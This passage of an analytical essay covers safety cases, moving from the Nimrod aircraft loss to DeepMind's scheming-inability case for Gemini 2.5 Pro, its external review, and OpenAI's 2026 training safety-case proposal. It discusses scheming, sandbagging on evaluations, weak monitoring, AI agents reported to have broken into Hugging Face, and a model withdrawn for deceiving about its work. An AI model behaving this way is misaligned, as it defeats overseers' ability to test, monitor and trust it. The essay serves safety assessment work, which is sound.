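Looking for danger has a drawback too. In the experiments with political syllogisms, suspicious readers rejected more valid arguments as well as more invalid ones. A reviewer who wants every system to fail may likewise reject sound safety arguments along with flawed ones. Somebody still has to decide whether to let the aircraft fly, and a list of dangers isn't enough to make that decision.

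In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases also affect regulators, leading them to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew companies that presented the same cases for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked.

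This is one person's impression, but the comparison is a good one because it changes only the type of regulation and keeps the equipment and arguments the same. However, it concerns assessors, while Leveson's main point is about authors and could be true even if every assessor were impartial. The same thread includes a warning for critics that a system may still be safe even if its safety argument has serious flaws, just as a bad argument for AI doom can have a true conclusion.

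Haddon-Cave agreed with much of Leveson's diagnosis but wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called safety cases "invaluable" but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket".

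He was also wary of diagrams. A GSN chart begins with the goal of showing that the system is safe, so he thought it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had seen charts that were yards long. He also repeated a warning from Kelly, whose research had done much to popularise GSN, that complex coloured diagrams can make authors and viewers overconfident. Eriksson's experiment with an irrelevant equation tested the same worry, but here it comes from experience.

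### Writing the doubts into the argument

Many practitioners accept that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and respond by requiring authors to include arguments against their own case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now recommend a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its aim as "indefeasible" assurance, meaning that no remaining doubt should be able to overturn the decision.

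In this approach, authors record defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim unless someone answers them. For the claim that bread stuck in a toaster won't start a fire, one defeater is that crumbs may clog the timer after a year of use. The engineers can answer it by testing old toasters. If three out of 100 fail to switch off, the engineers have to change the design or give up the claim. They can't answer the doubt by adding more successful tests of new toasters, because those tests don't address crumbs that build up with use.

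This should make it harder to ignore a known problem, and it gives outsiders a list of places to start looking. But authors still choose which doubts to record. A motivated author could include many that are easy to answer and leave out one that is hard to answer, just as someone drawing an argument map could fill it with weak objections.

The Nimrod case also shows that recording a doubt may not be enough. Requiring an answer to every doubt helps only if someone can reject a bad answer. An open hazard is much like an unanswered defeater, and BAE Systems had recorded the most important one, H73. If the project team had refused to accept any safety case with open hazards, H73 would have stopped the process. Instead, the team closed the question by calling the risk tolerable.

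Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic. He says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

### Do safety cases work?

One disaster can't show whether formal presentation reduces motivated reasoning. Investigators study safety cases closely after a crash or explosion, but have little reason to study a good one that prevented an accident. The Nimrod review shows that a bad safety case can give people a false sense of security, but not how often this happens or whether XV230 would have survived under a different system.

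*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* treats the effectiveness of safety work as a mostly open question. Standards for cars, railways and radioactive waste recommend safety cases, but *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known even about what safety experts thought of them.

In a report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and gathered the evidence for and against each. The interviews, however, show only what practitioners believe about the benefits. To show that safety cases prevent accidents, researchers would have to compare similar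 systems with and without them, which is hard because industries that use safety cases differ in many other ways from those that don't.

There is better evidence that published safety arguments contain mistakes. William Greenwell and colleagues compiled *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) from a survey of real examples. Their list includes omitting key evidence and ignoring available counter-evidence, which fairly describes how the Nimrod safety case's authors treated the record of fuel leaks. Finding a fallacy shows that an argument's authors and reviewers accepted bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

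Some researchers want to translate safety arguments into symbolic logic so that a computer can check them. Patrick Graydon questioned this in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015). He thought it was unclear whether this would be worthwhile, and pointed out that fewer people would be able to read the result. A proof assistant could have confirmed that a fire was unlikely if leaks were rare and the duct was usually off, but it could not have shown that crews used the duct throughout the flight. The mechanics and crews at Kinloss knew such things, and they would have found a safety case in symbolic logic even harder to correct.

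Adding probabilities has a similar problem. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually present an example where the calculation gives a plausible answer, and rarely test their method with controlled experiments or historical cases. Such examples are weak evidence because an author can adjust the inputs until the result looks right.

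The record of modern aircraft suggests that checking works best when engineers verify that a system meets its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident has resulted from a failure in this step, although engineers do it mostly with code reviews and tests and very little formal proof. They trace the failures to an earlier stage, when people decide what could go wrong and what the system must do about it. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor led the flight software to push the nose down, and the engineers had not dealt properly with the danger of a single sensor failing.

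## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The safety case is public. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent three months looking for its weaknesses and reported them in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

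It is very hard to prove that a language model has the goals its developers intended. DeepMind avoided the problem by arguing that the model couldn't do severe harm, whatever its goals were. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

### Two abilities a schemer would need

As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
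2. DeepMind will oversee its AI systems at least as closely as its employees.
3. So a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.
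6. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind labelled its support for the claim about oversight "threat modelling and examples", and its support for step 4 "expert consensus". For step 5, its researchers gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The safety case covers use of the model inside the company and extends to the model's immediate successors within four months.

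A schemer would need both abilities, so DeepMind only has to show that one is missing, and its argument can still hold if one set of tests is wrong. Suppose each set has a 10% chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 1%. But a model that recognises it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could make both sets wrong at once.

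Barrett and colleagues also doubt that lacking one ability is enough, and they want DeepMind to show that both are missing. A system with no situational awareness of its own might, for example, get the relevant facts from its users. If both findings are required, neither can serve as a backup for the other, and with the same 10% error rates, the chance that both are right is 81%.

### Twenty doubts, half of them DeepMind's own

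The review team had six members, who each worked about one day a week. They used Assurance 2.0, which requires an answer to every defeater, or specific doubt. They analysed the safety case as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and checked each part against the method's rules. Under these rules, the terms in a claim must be defined, and each step from smaller claims to a bigger one needs a stated reason why the smaller claims are enough. A test result also needs an argument for why it supports the claim, but DeepMind had attached its results directly to the claims without this argument.

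Checking the top claim revealed differences in its strength and scope. In DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the abstract it is "almost certainly incapable" of it. The text mostly discusses harm through scheming. Phuong had clarified the top claim before the project began, and the reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They still recommended narrowing the claim to what the argument supports, or adding arguments about other kinds of harm.

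Two reviewers then each took half of the argument, wrote down every doubt they could find, and criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already identified ten of these, including the possibilities that AI systems act too fast for human overseers and that companies will save money by overseeing them less closely. It had also warned readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt".

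Printing weaknesses beside the claims they threaten is a point in favour of the format, since an author who wants to hide a weakness doesn't usually do that. But DeepMind called its defeaters important and still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The Nimrod's engineers had also recorded the most important hazard without resolving it.

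### Following one doubt to its consequence

In DeepMind's diagram, step 1 rests on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers looked for the promised threat modelling and examples but found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies.

They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, because ordinary controls had failed to stop a bad change.

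If one careless change can do that much damage, it isn't clear that someone who wanted to cause the damage would need to be very good at concealment. So it wouldn't help DeepMind much to reply that these were accidents and that its argument is about scheming.

A better reply concerns the meaning of "severe harm", which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's update meets this threshold but Knight Capital's loss does not, so one of their two main counterexamples fails by their own definition. In a different paper, DeepMind researchers describe severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and a computer outage might not qualify. DeepMind can therefore defend the premise by setting the threshold very high, but then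 its conclusion would not cover a $2 billion disaster.

If the premise fails, there is no longer a reason to think that a schemer needs the stealth of the best humans. A model could score well below them on every stealth test and still be stealthy enough to do severe harm, so even accurate test results would no longer support the conclusion. The case would then depend on showing that the model lacks situational awareness.

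The reviewers suggest that DeepMind could repair the safety case either by lowering the threshold for dangerous stealth and testing against that, or by providing evidence that its overseers and monitoring systems work under realistic pressure. They also want to know who would use the model, since "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

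### What the tests support

The evidence about situational awareness was weaker than it first appeared. Nine of the eleven tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests.

If a model with situational awareness failed any given kind of test half the time, it would fail all of eleven unrelated tests only about once in 2,000 attempts (0.5¹¹), but all of three about once in eight.

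The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time, although this may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers weighed a result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. For example, a model judged to have a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability might fail a test for it. If every model with the ability would pass, the failure rules out the ability. If half of them would fail, because the test is poor or the models are sandbagging, the chance falls only to about 11% (0.1 / 0.9). DeepMind had named sandbagging as a possible problem, but the reviewers found no argument ruling it out.

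Their ratings show how far the evidence reaches:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show the stealth of the best humans on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth of the best humans in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the kinds of situational awareness that DeepMind measured | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

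The conclusion now covers only what the model did in a particular set of tests, rather than what it could do. One reason is that DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, while employees may use it with tools, stored memories and other software. The reviewers divided such a system into eleven components and say DeepMind's tests covered only one.

They didn't put numbers on these ratings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence valued the exercise for making them examine it from different angles, but the team found the outputs "not directly useful".

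### Bias among authors and reviewers

Barrett and colleagues say that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case when developers write it themselves. They list supporting a deployment decision, inviting feedback and heading off regulation among DeepMind's possible reasons for publishing, but they don't show that any of these biased the argument. The most suggestive detail is that DeepMind supports its claim that a dangerous system needs situational awareness by citing a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues that also discusses failures that don't require it. That could be selective reading, or DeepMind may have thought those failures were irrelevant to scheming.

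The reviewers tried to counter such biases by setting out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. They also read the case separately before discussing it, so that they would not all adopt the same view. They advise companies to publish safety cases under the organisation's name, because employees can find criticism uncomfortable and the company is responsible for the release.

The reviewers have interests too. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and some of the faults the reviewers list are departures from guidance he co-wrote. For instance, that guidance discourages arguments of the form "the model lacks this ability or that one". The team also set out to investigate whether outside review is valuable, and concluded that it is.

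The review team's own records raise doubts about how much the method added. Many of the problems the team later worked out in detail had been obvious to them at the first reading. They also lost some points from that reading during the structured work, such as the objection that a model might be partly able to scheme. However, they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped them notice problems straight away. Measuring the method's contribution would require another team of similar experts to review the same case without it.

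The reviewers also set an extremely demanding standard. They judged the case as a justification for deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They point out that safety assurance for systems that could do severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure, so no set of tests like DeepMind's could have passed. This is a good reason to require other kinds of evidence, but it also made a negative verdict almost inevitable.

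DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but Barrett and colleagues don't report any reply or any change to the safety case. They praise the company for publishing it and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Their most useful objections are easy for others to check because each is aimed at a specific claim. This single round of criticism took about four months of full-time work in total.

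### Do safety cases suit AI?

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for the most advanced models. They acknowledged the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, and noted that there was little evidence either way. The evidence from older industries is also thin, so it can't settle the question for AI.

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the method behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases usually argue that a finished model is safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They say aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument. A safety case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document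 that rubber-stamps a decision.

DeepMind's safety case largely fits this description. A developer could answer that nobody designs a language model's abilities part by part, as engineers design a jet engine, so a safety case for a model has to rely more on tests. But developers do make choices that affect safety, such as changing how they train a model to limit what it can do with biological weapons, and they could explain those choices in a safety case.

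Feakins and colleagues also found AI researchers misusing the older literature. For example, one influential paper suggested reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave had proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, but authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

Their main argument is that AI developers who don't use the methods of safety-critical industries can't cite those industries' experience to justify having safety cases. This is right, but it shows only that the current justification fails, not that adopting the full method would make AI safer. That would depend on how well the method works in those industries.

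Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance. As Feakins and colleagues report, he also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his complaint about the method but not his doubt about the companies, since a firm that expects a rival to release a model next month has a strong incentive to settle for safety on paper only.

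Language models might make reviews faster and cheaper. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and a different group of colleagues proposed using them to estimate how much confidence the claims in a safety case deserve. But language models that grade answers sometimes accept text that merely looks like reasoning. Relying on a model to judge its own safety case would be especially risky, since a scheming model would have a reason to approve it.

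### OpenAI's proposal

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

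The documents would cover the model's goals, the barriers that contain it, and the systems that monitor it. For example, developers would check whether a model can tell that it is being tested, which is relevant to sandbagging. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

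The first reviewers would be senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto a training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The rule would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down a worrying incident.

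Giving several people a veto is better than giving it to one, but all of these people work for a company that needs to release new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would ideally also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he praises the proposal but says that following all of it would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stops it.

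OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI had also announced in September that it would let outside organisations assess its safety cases for training, internal use and public release, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

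Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, far more time than DeepMind's reviewers had. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

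Critics think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

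The Nimrod case, in which nobody asked the mechanics, supports Von Arx's concern. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees may never hear from the person who knows that a monitoring system keeps breaking down.

### Could a developer still argue inability?

For the strongest models of late 2026, a general argument like DeepMind's no longer looks credible. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's agents could do real damage outside their intended environment. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

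None of this proves that a model has the stealth of the best humans, since agents can break into a company and still get caught. These incidents also involved OpenAI's models, while DeepMind's argument was about one of Google's. But a developer who claims inability has to show that the model lacks an important ability, and tests that recently missed serious failures are poor evidence of that. Developers are also trying to build some of these abilities, because a model that understands its situation and can plan is more useful, though potentially more dangerous.

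Narrower arguments could still work. A developer might show that a small model can't carry out a particular kind of attack, or that a model can't send messages from a computer with no network connection. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The second kind of argument depends more on the model's surroundings than on the model, so it fails if the barriers fail.

Anthropic researchers prepared for this situation in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, they sketched arguments for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, undermine monitoring or sandbag its tests. The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI take a similar approach:

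- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards.
- Demanding tests don't lead it to try.
- It hasn't tried during internal use.
- Its reasoning would be detectable if it did.

All four could be true of a model that is able to scheme. They are also harder for outsiders to check than an inability claim. DeepMind published its tests, so anyone with access to Gemini 2.5 Pro can repeat them, but finding out what OpenAI's models learned to do for a reward requires access to the company's training records.
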